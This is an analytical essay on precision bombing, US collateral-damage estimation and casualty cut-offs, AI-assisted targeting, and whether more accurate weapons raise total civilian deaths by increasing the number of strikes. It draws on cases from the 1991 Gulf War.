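# Precision bombing, civilian harm and the number of strikes, and what the record implies for AI-assisted targeting

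## What do precision and AI-assisted targeting mean in practice?

Precision bombing means attacking chosen points on the ground with air-launched weapons accurate enough that it usually takes only one or two to hit. Since the 1990s it has mostly meant using guided munitions, bombs and missiles that steer to their aim point by laser, satellite signal or another sensor. AI-assisted targeting is newer and comes earlier in the process. Software searches satellite images, drone video, phone records and other data, and proposes people or places to strike. Armed forces defend both by arguing that better aim and better information let them fight while killing fewer civilians. Critics answer that accuracy also makes more targets acceptable to strike, so harm per strike (the average number of civilians killed or injured in one strike) can fall while total harm (the number for the whole campaign) stays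 level or rises.

Both sides lean on the word "precision", and it covers less than it seems to.

### Hitting the aim point

Where an unguided bomb lands depends on the aircraft's speed and heading, the wind and the moment of release. A crew that releases half a second late can miss by hundreds of feet (Air Force Magazine, 2010). *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) defines the standard measure of accuracy, circular error probable, as the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the weapons should fall. If the misses follow the usual bell curve and C is the circular error probable, the chance that a bomb lands within a distance r of the aim point is 1 − (1/2)^((r/C)²), which gives 50 percent within one circular error probable and about 94 percent within two. Guided weapons miss badly more often than this formula predicts, because a bomb whose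 guidance fails can land far from the aim point.

In laser guidance, someone keeps a laser pointed at the target from the aircraft that drops the bomb, a second aircraft or the ground. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflected light and moves the fins to steer towards it. US aircraft dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia between February 1972 and February 1973. By Watts's figures, nearly half were direct hits and over two-thirds landed within 25 feet, though more than 3,000 missed by more than that. A few years earlier, pilots dive-bombing defended targets in North Vietnam with unguided bombs had a circular error of about 500 feet. The main drawback of laser guidance was that cloud, smoke or dust could block the laser.

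Satellite guidance removed that limit. The best-known example is the Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, a kit that bolts onto an ordinary bomb. It combines an inertial navigation system, which tracks the bomb's own motion, with GPS signals to steer the bomb to a set of coordinates in any weather. B-2 bombers first used it in combat over Serbia in 1999, with a circular error of about 4 metres, less than half its average in tests. Each JDAM cost under $33,000, which was cheap enough to use in large numbers. But the bomb flies to the coordinates it is given, so it will hit the wrong building if the coordinates are for the wrong building.

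People usually describe the gain in precision by counting sorties, where a sortie is one flight by one aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Casualties* (2003), a job that took 1,000 sorties in the Second World War and 30 in Vietnam could be done in 1991 by one stealth aircraft with two laser-guided bombs, as the circular error fell from 3,300 feet to 400 and then to 10. Hallion calculates in *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* that a 90 percent chance of hitting a target 60 feet by 100 with unguided 2,000-pound bombs required 9,070 bombs in the Second World War, 1,100 in Korea and 176 in Vietnam. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the error, so when the error fell by a factor of two and a half between Korea and Vietnam, the number of bombs fell by a factor of just over six.

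The improvement in accuracy is enormous, but these comparisons somewhat overstate it. Air Force Magazine puts the average bomber's error at 1,200 feet in 1943 and about 1,000 by the end of the war, which would close most of the gap between the Second World War and Hallion's figure for Korea. The GAO, then the US Congress's General Accounting Office, found that the 1991 air campaign had not demonstrated the "one target, one bomb" performance that the Pentagon and its contractors advertised. Coalition aircraft used an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target they destroyed.

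Most of the munitions used in the 1991 Gulf War were unguided, although television footage suggested otherwise. Amos Fox, a critic of strategies built on precision, gives the guided share as roughly 8 percent in 1991, 29 percent in the Kosovo war of 1999, 60 percent in Afghanistan in 2001 and 68 percent in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Some accounts put Kosovo at 35 percent. The share rose between the two Iraq wars mainly because US forces used far fewer unguided munitions. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013) puts the number of unguided munitions at over 210,000 in 1991 and fewer than 10,000 in 2003. Together with Fox's percentages, those totals imply that the number of guided weapons was similar in the two wars, somewhere near 18,000.

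### What the bomb does when it arrives

Guiding a bomb more accurately does not change how far its blast and fragments kill, which depends on the explosive. A 2,000-pound bomb holds 945 pounds of tritonal, an explosive about a fifth more powerful than TNT, inside a steel case that breaks into fragments. Conetta (2017), drawing largely on US Army manuals, reports that it kills, destroys or severely damages almost everything within 35 metres. Unprotected troops have an 83 percent chance of an incapacitating injury within 100 metres and a 55 percent chance between 100 and 200 metres. The safe distance is about a kilometre. These figures are for people in the open. Walls give some shelter but can also collapse.

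A family 30 metres from the aim point is within the 35-metre blast radius whether a JDAM hits that point exactly or misses by its usual 4 metres. Conetta argues that the wide blast area is part of why these weapons succeed, since a bomb only has to land close enough for the blast to reach the target.

When bombs are more accurate, planners can use less explosive. A 500-pound bomb, which has a lethal radius of about 20 metres, can do the job of a larger one if it lands close enough to the target. David Deptula, a retired US general who commanded patrols over northern Iraq, told Defense Daily that when Iraqi forces parked anti-aircraft missiles beside mosques, he had his crews load 500-pound bombs filled with concrete instead of explosive. Such a bomb works only with a direct hit, so a commander who chooses to protect civilians this way needs precise guidance.

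### Choosing the right aim point

Misidentification means striking a person or place wrongly believed to be a military target, however accurately the weapon lands. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the operators of a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul that they believed was carrying enemy fighters. The missile hit the car, so the strike would count as a success if judged by circular error probable. Seven children were among the dead, Fox writes, and the US military later called the strike a mistake.

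Accuracy can mean hitting the intended point or identifying the right target, and much of the public argument confuses the two. Engineers had largely solved the problem of hitting a fixed point by about 2000. Identifying the right target depends on intelligence, and Watts stresses that guided munitions are wasteful without target information as precise as they are. Military effort has therefore shifted from delivering bombs to finding and identifying targets, which is the problem AI-assisted targeting is meant to address.

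### From nomination to strike

Three rules of international law govern how attackers choose and strike targets. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to give warning where circumstances permit. In Just Security, a law and policy journal, several writers who have served in military operations argue that precautions protect civilians more in practice than proportionality does, because proportionality weighs two things that are hard to measure. The law judges attackers by what they knew or should have known beforehand, so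 a strike with a terrible result may still have been lawful.

Armed forces apply these rules through the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to assessing the result. The American version is well documented. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing, divides it into six phases:

1. Commanders set the objectives, along with limits that come from the law and from the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how forces may fire.
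2. Analysts develop targets. Somebody nominates a building, a unit or a person; intelligence agencies examine what it is, where it is and what it does, and vote on it; other staff check that a strike would be lawful and would serve the objectives.
3. Planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the civilian harm.
4. A commander approves the strike, refuses it or passes it to a higher level.
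5. Crews plan and fly the mission.
6. Analysts assess the damage, including damage to civilians, and the results feed the next round.

Over time, the second phase can produce a target bank, a stored list of possible targets that a force prepares before or during a war. For targets that appear suddenly or move, the fifth phase includes a faster loop in which crews find, fix, track, target, engage and assess them, sometimes within minutes.

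Two important safeguards in this process are positive identification and the no-strike list. The governing instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01* (2009), defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. Commanders may require two separate sources for it, such as a phone intercept and an earlier intelligence report, and if a drone loses sight of a suspect, the crew must identify him again. The no-strike list names places that forces may not attack. Schools and hospitals are in its most sensitive category, and a building whose purpose is unknown also counts as protected. A protected place can lose that status if the enemy uses it for military purposes and ignores a warning. The list depends on the accuracy of the underlying database, which the instruction tells commands to check for wrong coordinates and labels.

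### The collateral damage estimate

Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians or civilian objects from an attack on a military target. The American method for predicting it starts with five questions, paraphrased here: Can I positively identify the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon? Can I reduce the harm with a different weapon or method and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians do I expect to hurt or kill? Is that harm excessive, or does someone above me need to decide?

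The analyst works through up to five levels. At each one he draws a circle showing how far the weapon's effects could reach and checks for civilians or civilian buildings inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and he can stop. Otherwise, he looks for a way to shrink the circle or shield what lies inside it, by choosing a guided bomb instead of an unguided one, a delayed fuse so that the bomb bursts inside the building, a different direction of approach, or an aim point towards the far side. Nobody counts people until the fifth level, when these measures have run out.

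Analysts estimate casualties by multiplying the affected area by the population density and a casualty factor. Suppose 400 square metres of an apartment block lie within the circle, the tables give one person per 10 square metres at night, and the casualty factor is 0.25. The estimate is then 40 people × 0.25, or ten casualties. The tables give separate densities for day and night to reflect local habits, and analysts should use direct observation instead where they have it.

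According to the Joint Staff's briefing, the method does not account for weapon malfunctions, delivery errors, changed tactics, or civilians whose presence nobody knew of, such as people walking past. It also misses errors in identification, because analysts identify the target first and every later step assumes they were right. If they mistake a family for fighters, the family is treated as part of the target and adds nothing to the estimate of civilian harm.

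The estimate is compared with a casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is refused. In Just Security's example, an estimate of two deaths moves the decision from a targeting team to a one-star general. Defense Daily traces the practice to October 2001, when a military lawyer stopped a drone strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove that the four men around him were bodyguards. Afterwards, commanders wanted a number settled in advance. The cut-off was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, though it varied with the target's value.

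A strike expected to exceed the cut-off can still go ahead if a superior approves it. Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, recalled asking his superiors for permission to go to 15 and getting it "100 times out of 100". The cut-off is also separate from the legal test, which sets no number. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, saying it had found the values neither effective nor useful, but according to Just Security the authority to approve strikes still depends on tolerance levels for civilian casualties. Casualty estimation has also survived; a 2026 course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff includes a worksheet for it.

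The accuracy of the estimates is harder to judge than it should be. Marc Garlasco, who selected targets for the Pentagon in 2003 and later investigated airstrikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the military does not check its predicted deaths against the actual ones, and that his team relied on old census figures in 2003. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, reports that predictions and outcomes differ. The Pentagon answers that it updates the method routinely and that too many factors affect civilian deaths to isolate the effect of one tool, but this seems a weak reason not to compare predicted deaths with actual ones.

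The procedure also takes time. According to an article in Just Security, it grew out of counter-insurgency, and much of it would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength. When troops are under fire, a pilot or a controller on the ground makes a quick version of the estimate instead.

### Software that proposes and weapons that choose

A decision-support system is software that combines data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, follows one through a fictional strike ("kill chain" means the steps from finding a target to hitting it). Algorithms compare satellite images of a town and flag a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The military tracks every phone that enters the site, and a language model translates a text sent from one of them as "launching soon".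 The system matches the phone to a man named Christo. Based on his posts, his contacts and his movements past hacked cameras, it gives him a risk score of seven out of ten for membership of the opposing army, which meets the threshold. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and confirms the system's assessment without getting through it all. A drone's software then labels the people loading the trucks as military-aged males, and the analyst recommends a strike.

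Airwars wrote the story as a warning, and an invented case cannot show how often such systems err, but it does show where the software is used in the targeting cycle. Nearly all of it is used to find and identify targets, work that guided bombs left to people, and much of its appeal is its speed. A person still approves the target, at least formally, but three minutes with machine-translated evidence may not be enough to make that approval a meaningful check.

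An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A laser-guided bomb does not qualify, because a person picks the target it steers itself to. An armed drone flown by a remote pilot does not qualify either. People decide beforehand what kind of target an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long, but nobody approves the particular vehicle or person it hits.

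The US Air Force came close to buying an autonomous weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System. Watts describes it as a flying weapon of about 100 pounds that would search 50 to 100 square kilometres with a laser sensor, recognise a target such as a missile launcher, and destroy it by crashing into it. The recognition software was fairly mature, but the Air Force chose not to produce the weapon because of qualms about losing real-time human oversight, even over so small an area. The Army adopted the idea in its own programme, which it cancelled in 2010.

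## How could a more accurate weapon lead to more civilian deaths?

Total harm, H, is the number of strikes in a campaign, N, multiplied by the harm per strike, h:

H = N × h

A more accurate weapon lowers h, the harm per strike. If N, the number of strikes, stays the same, total harm H falls in proportion. If N rises, the reduction in H is smaller, and if N rises far enough, H increases. When h falls to a fraction f of its old value, H falls only if N grows by a factor of less than 1/f. For example, a weapon that halves the harm per strike reduces total harm only if the number of strikes less than doubles, and one that cuts it by a fifth does so only if strikes rise by less than a quarter.

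The terms for this effect come from energy economics. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) defines rebound as R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving), where the potential saving is what people would save if they changed nothing else. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an efficient air conditioner that should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year. If the owner uses 1 of those 10 kilowatt-hours by running it more, the rebound is 10 percent. For air strikes, rebound is the part of a safety gain that is lost because safer strikes lead to more strikes. If rebound exceeds 100 percent, total harm rises even though harm per strike has fallen. This is called backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient use of coal would make Britain burn more of it.

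The size of the rebound depends on elasticity, the percentage by which use changes when the cost changes by 1 percent. With an elasticity of −0.5, half the saving is lost. Similarly, if commanders order 0.5 percent more strikes when harm per strike falls by 1 percent, total harm falls by only about 0.5 percent. Backfire, a rise in total harm, requires the number of strikes to grow by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in harm per strike.

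### Shay's drones

Christopher Shay's *The Jevons Paradox and the Economy of Drone Strikes* applies Jevons's argument to American drones. Shay, then a doctoral student, was writing soon after a US drone killed Mullah Akhtar Muhammad Mansour, the leader of the Afghan Taliban, and his taxi driver. The strike took place well outside the Pakistani tribal areas where US drones had operated before.

In Shay's hypothetical example, a cruise missile fired at a militant leader would kill 20 civilians and a drone strike would kill 10. Choosing the drone saves 10 lives. But because each strike now kills fewer civilians, US leaders also target lower-ranking militants whom they would previously have left alone, and the additional strikes eventually cancel out the lives saved. Shay thinks this would take at least three additional strikes, but his own figures imply fewer. If each one also kills 10 civilians,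 the first brings the total back to 20 and the second raises it to 30. Three would be right if each additional strike killed about four civilians.

In this argument, US leaders want to avoid civilian deaths mainly for strategic reasons. Insurgents often try to provoke a government into violent overreaction, which turns civilians against it, and drones seem to let the government hit back without overreacting. Shay objects that people who live under the strikes care about the total number of deaths, not the average per strike. A long campaign of careful strikes could therefore produce as many recruits for the insurgency as a short, careless one. He offers no data on how leaders respond to safer weapons, and himself calls this elasticity "postulated".

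### Targets just above the cut-off

Shay does not say exactly how a safer weapon turns into more strikes. One route runs through the casualty cut-off value.

A hypothetical force has ten candidate targets. With its present bombs, striking them would kill 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38 civilians respectively. Commanders refuse any strike that would kill more than 10, so they strike three targets and kill 18 civilians, an average of 6 per strike. The force then acquires a weapon that halves the deaths at every target. The strikes that would have killed 14 and 18 civilians would now kill 7 and 9, so commanders approve them too. They strike five targets and kill 25 civilians, although the average per strike has fallen to 5.

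| Weapon | Cut-off | Targets struck | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| New (half the harm) | 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| New (half the harm) | 5 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Old | None | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| New (half the harm) | None | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The new weapon saves 9 lives at the original three targets, but strikes on the two added targets kill 16 people, so the rebound is 16/9, or 178 percent. If only the first of the two had been added, 16 people would have died across all four targets, 2 fewer than with the old weapon, and the rebound would have been 78 percent. If commanders had planned to strike all ten targets with either weapon, halving the harm would have saved 100 of 200 lives. With the cut-off, the new weapon instead leads to 7 more deaths, though far fewer people die than without the cut-off, whichever weapon is used.

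The effect depends largely on how many targets are just above the casualty limit. Halving the harm permits strikes that would previously have killed between 10 and 20 people. If the list had no such targets, deaths would fall from 18 to 9. The length of the list also matters. A weapon that cut the harm to a quarter would bring all ten targets under the limit, and striking them would kill 50 people. Every further improvement would then save lives because there would be no targets left to add, but the total would drop below 18 only if the harm at each target fell by more than 91 percent from its original level.

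In the example, the new weapon halved the harm at every target, but average harm per strike fell by only a sixth because commanders used the weapon on targets with more civilians nearby. Average harm per strike, calculated from casualty records, therefore depends on both the weapon and the choice of targets.

In *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, Schmitt (2005) wrote that greater precision lets attackers strike targets that were previously off-limits because of the expected harm to civilians. Many of these targets are in cities or are dual-use, such as a factory that makes both civilian and military goods. Attacks on them usually cause some civilian harm, so he concluded that permitting them means "a net increase in potential harm to the civilian population". He also noted that precision can reduce harm because attackers can use smaller charges and need fewer repeat strikes,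 and a campaign that achieves its purpose with fewer missions may end sooner. He did not quantify any of these effects.

The law does little to stop the total from growing. Schmitt stresses that proportionality depends on whether the harm is "excessive" relative to the military advantage, not on the extent of the harm alone. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* concludes that a rule applied strike by strike cannot account for accumulated deaths. All five strikes in the example could be lawful. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that decision-support systems expand the scale and speed at which forces can find and attack lawful targets. If such a system added a second, identical list of ten targets to the example, the deaths would double to 50 while the average stayed at 5.

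A fixed cut-off is a simplification, and in practice it might rise or fall. Schmitt observes that the better an attacker is at avoiding civilian harm, the more critically its own forces and everyone else will judge the harm it does cause. He attributes the American cut-off of 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to this scrutiny, since no law required it. If commanders lowered the cut-off in step with the weapon's improvement, from 10 to 5, they would strike the same three targets as before and 9 people would die, so the full reduction in deaths would remain. Whether greater accuracy leads to more deaths by this route therefore depends on how quickly commanders lower the cut-off as weapons improve.

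The cut-off may also not prevent any strikes. Conetta (2004), in *Disappearing the Dead*, cites a New York Times report that commanders in Iraq proposed more than 50 strikes expected to exceed the limit of 30 civilian deaths, and that the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved all of them. Schmitt, following Human Rights Watch, reports that 20 such targets were struck. If superiors always approve, the last two rows of the table are the better model, and greater accuracy only makes the same strikes safer. But the approvals do not prove that the limit had no effect, because planners may never propose a strike that they expect a superior to refuse. Conetta also quotes a military lawyer who, depending on the target's importance, had approved targets that could have caused some 3,000 civilian casualties and questioned others predicted to risk fewer than 20 lives. Where the limit varies with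 importance, a more accurate weapon permits strikes on targets that were not previously important enough to justify the expected deaths, much like Shay's lower-ranking militants.

Another possibility comes from research on energy rules. Stern describes a model by Fullerton and Ta in which somebody invents a cheaper way to meet an efficiency standard that is already binding. The invention saves no energy directly, because people would have met the standard anyway, but it makes energy services cheaper, so people use more of them. A cut-off for civilian harm could work similarly. With a better weapon, crews who now wait for nightfall or carry a smaller bomb to get below the limit might meet it without those precautions. Harm would then stay near the limit even at targets they could already strike.

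### Strikes that cost the attacker less

Strikes can also become more frequent because they are cheaper and kill fewer of the attacker's own forces, regardless of what happens to civilians. According to Schmitt, by 2005 a JDAM kit cost roughly $20,000 and most aircraft could easily be modified to carry the weapon. Armed drones reduced the expense and the risk further. *The Efficacy of U.S. Drone Strikes in Pakistan* puts the price of a typical Predator at $4.5 million and says it can watch a target for more than fourteen hours, compared with at most four for an F-16 fighter. It also has no pilot on board to be killed or captured. Brookings' *Why Drones Work*, a defence of the programme, counts fewer than 50 drone strikes under George W. Bush and over 400 in the next four years under Barack Obama. More recently, *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article, has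 used Jevons's paradox to help explain the spread of cheap drones, which it attributes to the sharp fall in the cost and weight of computing hardware.

We can't attribute all these strikes to accuracy. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a pure gain in efficiency from one "bundled" with other changes. In one field experiment, households that received efficient washing machines washed more, but the machines were also larger and gentler on clothes, so we can't tell from the experiment alone how much of the extra washing was due to the lower running cost. In Mexico, households that got an efficient air conditioner through a replacement scheme used more electricity afterward, perhaps because the new units were quieter.

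A drone combines accuracy with low cost, long endurance and no risk to a crew. If leaders order more strikes because they cannot lose a pilot, they would have been tempted to do so with a less accurate drone too, so the additional strikes are not rebound in the strict sense. The civilians killed in them still count toward H. But the remedy would be different, because making the weapon less accurate would raise the harm per strike without doing much to reduce the number of strikes.

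### Wars that would not otherwise happen

N × h describes a single campaign, but the weapons available may also affect the number of campaigns. Conetta argues that improved targeting lowers the threshold for going to war. He also argues that it encourages attacks on targets with a higher risk of civilian harm, so that air forces "spend down" their improved safety, and that it helps attackers collapse an enemy's government and infrastructure, with deadly chaos to follow.

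Attacks on riskier targets involve the same mechanism as the cut-off, with overconfidence added. Conetta lists mistaken strikes on residential areas, hospitals, wedding parties and a foreign embassy, and argues that commanders might not have attempted any of them without undue faith in precision. He may be right about some, but a list of mistakes cannot show what commanders would have done with less accurate weapons.

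Conetta points out that the United States has conducted air campaigns in a dozen countries since the Cold War ended, none of them against a threat to its existence. US forces used more than 70,000 bombs in Afghanistan and more than 150,000 in Iraq and Syria between 2001 and 2020. According to his 2004 monograph, overt US operations killed about 2,000 people from 1976 to 1989 and about 50,000 from the 1991 Gulf War to early 2004, counting both fighters and civilians. Conetta sees "no real paradox" here, because a country's war aims and its readiness to use force affect the death toll more than the accuracy of its bombs does.

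These totals show that precision does not guarantee few deaths, but they don't show that it caused the wars. Conetta (2002) described an American policy that accepted a lower threshold for using force, but his later monograph gives reasons for it other than precision. The Soviet collapse eased the fear that a regional war would escalate, possibly into a nuclear one, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 transformed the politics of intervention. The totals also leave out Vietnam, which was far deadlier than the wars that followed, because they start in 1976.

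N × h leaves out the deaths that follow when a state collapses. Conetta cites 160,000 deaths in Afghanistan and 300,000 in Iraq from war and the chaos after it, and says precision warfare should be judged by this toll. Air strikes killed only some of those people. Guided weapons can be blamed for the other deaths only if the United States would not have invaded without them, which nobody has established.

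Concern that these weapons make it too easy to enter wars extends beyond their opponents. Brookings concedes that "the very convenience of drone warfare" could draw the United States into conflicts that it might otherwise avoid. Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012) accepts that drones distinguish better between civilians and fighters, but treats this as secondary to whether a government should use force at all. If a campaign would not have happened without the weapon, all the civilian deaths it causes are additional, however few there are per strike.

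### Accurate strikes that fail

Fox proposes a mechanism that needs no new wars and no new targets. He calls it the "Precision Paradox". An accurate strike may still fail to achieve its purpose, the attacker strikes again or sends in ground forces, and each additional strike kills more civilians. He writes this as an equation, e = a + b + c + d, in which the letters stand for the steps of the argument, so there is nothing to calculate. A more useful way to write it is to split the number of strikes into the number of targets, T, and the strikes per target, k:

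H = T × k × h

Fox claims that k is higher than advocates of precision expect. In April 2003 two satellite-guided bombs hit the home of Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam Hussein's cousin, known as Chemical Ali, but he survived. US forces targeted 13 senior Iraqi leaders that spring and killed none of them. Fox estimates that the attempts killed more than 100 civilian bystanders. In Mosul, Islamic State fighters tunnelled from one building to the next, and each move led to another round of targeting and strikes. Fox adds that the paradox does not arise when the first strike achieves its purpose.

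The National Interest's *Are Smart Bombs Actually Killing More Civilians?* illustrates the idea by comparing five precise strikes that kill one civilian each with a single conventional strike that succeeds and kills two. The arithmetic is correct, but it is hard to see why the conventional strike should succeed the first time when the precise one fails four times. Unguided bombs miss more often, and neither kind will kill a target who has already left the building. Schmitt lists fewer repeat strikes as a benefit of precision. Fox himself reports an estimate from the 1991 Gulf War that one ton of guided munitions replaced 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones.

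k is almost certainly lower than it was with unguided bombing. Fox's argument is stronger against the promise of one bomb per target, and it may also hold when precision strikes are compared with ground troops, who can often see whether they have succeeded. It could also apply where planners choose a warhead so small that the target survives. Fox admits that he cannot support the theory with quantifiable analysis, because nobody can refight Mosul or Raqqa with unguided munitions and compare the results, so he calls it a heuristic rather than a law. The lack of that comparison also weakens his claim that precision raised civilian deaths in those battles.

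### What the extra strikes replace

Defenders of precision can point out that rebound is usually partial. Gillingham and colleagues reviewed studies of driving and electricity use in developed countries and found direct rebounds of roughly 5 to 40 percent, mostly between 5 and 25. They found little support for backfire. But Stern notes that rebound across a whole economy also includes knock-on effects, such as growth and shifts to more energy-intensive goods. Some newer estimates of economy-wide rebound are around 100 percent, though he says these need confirmation.

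Neither range can be used to estimate the rebound from a guided bomb. Drivers pay for their own fuel, whereas civilian deaths affect commanders only indirectly, through the law, their superiors, public opinion, their consciences or a growing insurgency. A cut-off can also make the number of strikes jump, while a driver would respond gradually. Energy economists count the extra driving as a benefit to the driver and weigh it against the pollution it causes other people. Additional strikes may have military value too, but most of the harm to civilians falls on people who had no say in them. The energy studies are still a good reason to doubt that backfire is automatic.

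The better reply is that the extra strikes may replace deadlier attacks. In the worked example, the new weapon raised civilian deaths from air strikes from 18 to 25. If the army would otherwise have shelled or stormed the two additional targets, and killed more than 7 civilians in doing so, the new weapon saved civilian lives overall.

A Brookings article argues that drones put fewer civilians at risk than other kinds of strike. In December 2009 the United States fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at a suspected training camp in Yemen and killed over 30 people, most of them women and children. The article argues that a drone watching the camp would probably have revealed them, and that its much smaller warhead would have killed fewer people if the attack had gone ahead. It says that even on unfavourable estimates, drones killed about one civilian for every three militants, a lower ratio than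 for other kinds of strike. Pakistan's own military operations could be worse. Fair (2012), in *For Now, Drones Are the Best Option*, notes that they had displaced up to 4 million people. War on the Rocks' *Striking Back on the Drone Debate* says Pakistani air attacks were generally less accurate than drone strikes and used larger weapons.

These comparisons are persuasive about harm per strike, but they partly assume that drones do not increase the number of strikes. Fair argues that drones are the best alternative once the United States has decided to kill someone, but having drones may affect that decision. Brookings argues that raids in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were often too dangerous to attempt, and accepts that doing nothing is sometimes the most sensible alternative. If raids were often too dangerous, many drone strikes did not replace one. It is easier to believe that precision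 weapons replace other attacks in a war already under way, where troops who cannot get a guided bomb will call for artillery, than in a campaign that drones made possible.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

All these mechanisms can produce the same overall figures, with more strikes and less harm per strike. Telling them apart requires records of individual decisions, including the targets that commanders refused or never proposed.

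The cut-off mechanism is the easiest to test. For every target struck with a new weapon, analysts could repeat the collateral damage estimate as if they had only the old one. If many of the targets would then have exceeded the limit, the new weapon's accuracy allowed those strikes. A cut-off prevents few strikes in empty desert, so if strikes increase there as fast as in towns, low cost is a likelier explanation than a better civilian estimate. To test Fox's account, researchers would need to know how many strikes were made on each target and whether each strike achieved its purpose. If precision strikes are replacing other attacks, then shelling, ground assaults and raids by allied armies should fall in the same districts as precision strikes rise.

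A sudden change in the rules helps separate their effect from the weapon's, because the weapon stays the same. *Double Standards* (2021) uses one such change in the American drone campaign in Pakistan. Researchers can't use this method to study how guided weapons affect the decision to go to war, because there are few wars to compare and each has many causes. The best evidence would be records of leaders discussing whether they would act without guided weapons.

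The public data fall well short of this. Just Security notes that the official American totals for strikes outside recognised war zones are not broken down by country or date. Official figures also do not show how many were signature strikes, which target groups for suspicious behaviour without knowing who the people are. Researchers who treat a whole campaign as a drone campaign will also count deaths from other weapons. Human Rights Watch reports, for example, that a cruise missile attack in Yemen killed 41 civilians in 2009. In Pakistan, according to War on the Rocks, witnesses may have blamed American drones for attacks by Pakistani aircraft. The count of civilians also depends on how civilians are defined. Brookings reports that the US government counted every man of military age in the blast area as a combatant unless it later found that he was innocent, and that it gave such inquiries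 low priority.

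## Did guided bombs spare civilians in the air wars of 1991 to 2003?

Between 1991 and 2003 the United States and its allies fought four large air campaigns, against Iraq, Yugoslavia, the Taliban in Afghanistan, and Iraq again. Over those years guided munitions rose from under a tenth of the weapons used to about two-thirds. As far as anyone can calculate, civilian deaths per weapon did not fall from one campaign to the next, which suggests that accuracy was not what mattered most. All four campaigns still killed far fewer civilians than American bombing in Vietnam, and a large share of the deaths they caused came from a few kinds of strike.

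### The Gulf War, 1991

The coalition bombed Iraq and its army in Kuwait for 43 days. The US Air Force chief of staff, Merrill McPeak, put the total at 84,200 tons of munitions, including 7,400 tons of guided ones, and estimated that 90 percent of the guided weapons hit their targets. The reported hit rate for unguided weapons was 25 percent. The coalition used about 230,000 weapons in all. Watts counts 210,000 unguided munitions, and a comparison in Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* implies about 20,000 guided ones.

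According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon said in July 1991 that careful targeting and guided munitions had minimised civilian casualties. Congress had required it to estimate those casualties, but the public version of its report contained no figure.

Iraq refused to admit investigators from Middle East Watch, a division of Human Rights Watch, during their research, so they interviewed scores of people who had fled to Jordan and compared their accounts with official and hospital figures. They concluded that bombs and missiles had killed thousands of civilians rather than hundreds, with an upper limit of perhaps 2,500 to 3,000. This was a judgement, since nobody had counted bodies across the country. The Iraqi government had announced 428 deaths by 3 February, then 7,000 eleven days later, without evidence for the increase. The directors of two Baghdad hospitals described roughly 500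 deaths in total, but the bombing hit southern cities harder than the capital. In *Sanctuary from Above*, Meilinger cites estimates ranging from under 1,000 to Greenpeace's 5,000.

Many of the deaths that Middle East Watch documented resulted from decisions about when and what to bomb. Coalition aircraft attacked bridges at Nasiriyya, Falluja and Samawa in daylight, when people were crossing them or shopping nearby. By local accounts, these attacks killed some 330 civilians. The aircraft could have bombed the bridges at night and attacked targets away from towns during the day. In western Iraq, crews hunting mobile missile launchers hit buses full of refugees, and attacks on Bedouin tents killed at least 46 people. According to *1,000 Iraqi Civilians Died in Illegal Attacks, Rights Group Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1991), Middle East Watch attributed about a third of all the deaths to attacks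 that broke the laws of war. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, rejected the accusation.

The deadliest single strike came at about 4:30 a.m. on 13 February, when US aircraft bombed the Amiriyah civil-defence shelter in Baghdad. Iraqi reports gave a death toll of 200 to 300. US officials said intercepted signals, camouflage paint, a barbed-wire fence and soldiers at the site had indicated a military command centre. They knew the building had served as a shelter during the Iran–Iraq war, but gave no warning that they no longer considered it protected. Neighbours said civilians had been using it since the first days of the bombing. The bombs hit the building the planners had chosen, so more accurate guidance would not have prevented the deaths. This misidentification accounts for about a tenth of the deaths in Middle East Watch's upper estimate. Afterwards, Cheney reportedly ordered the Joint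 Chiefs of Staff to review every target in Baghdad before a raid.

Some evidence also favours guided weapons. The coalition said it used only guided weapons on downtown Baghdad, but would not say what it had dropped on other cities. Civilian buildings appeared to have suffered considerably more damage in Basra than in Baghdad. Middle East Watch suspected that unguided bombs were the reason, which seems likely, though it had no munitions records to prove it.

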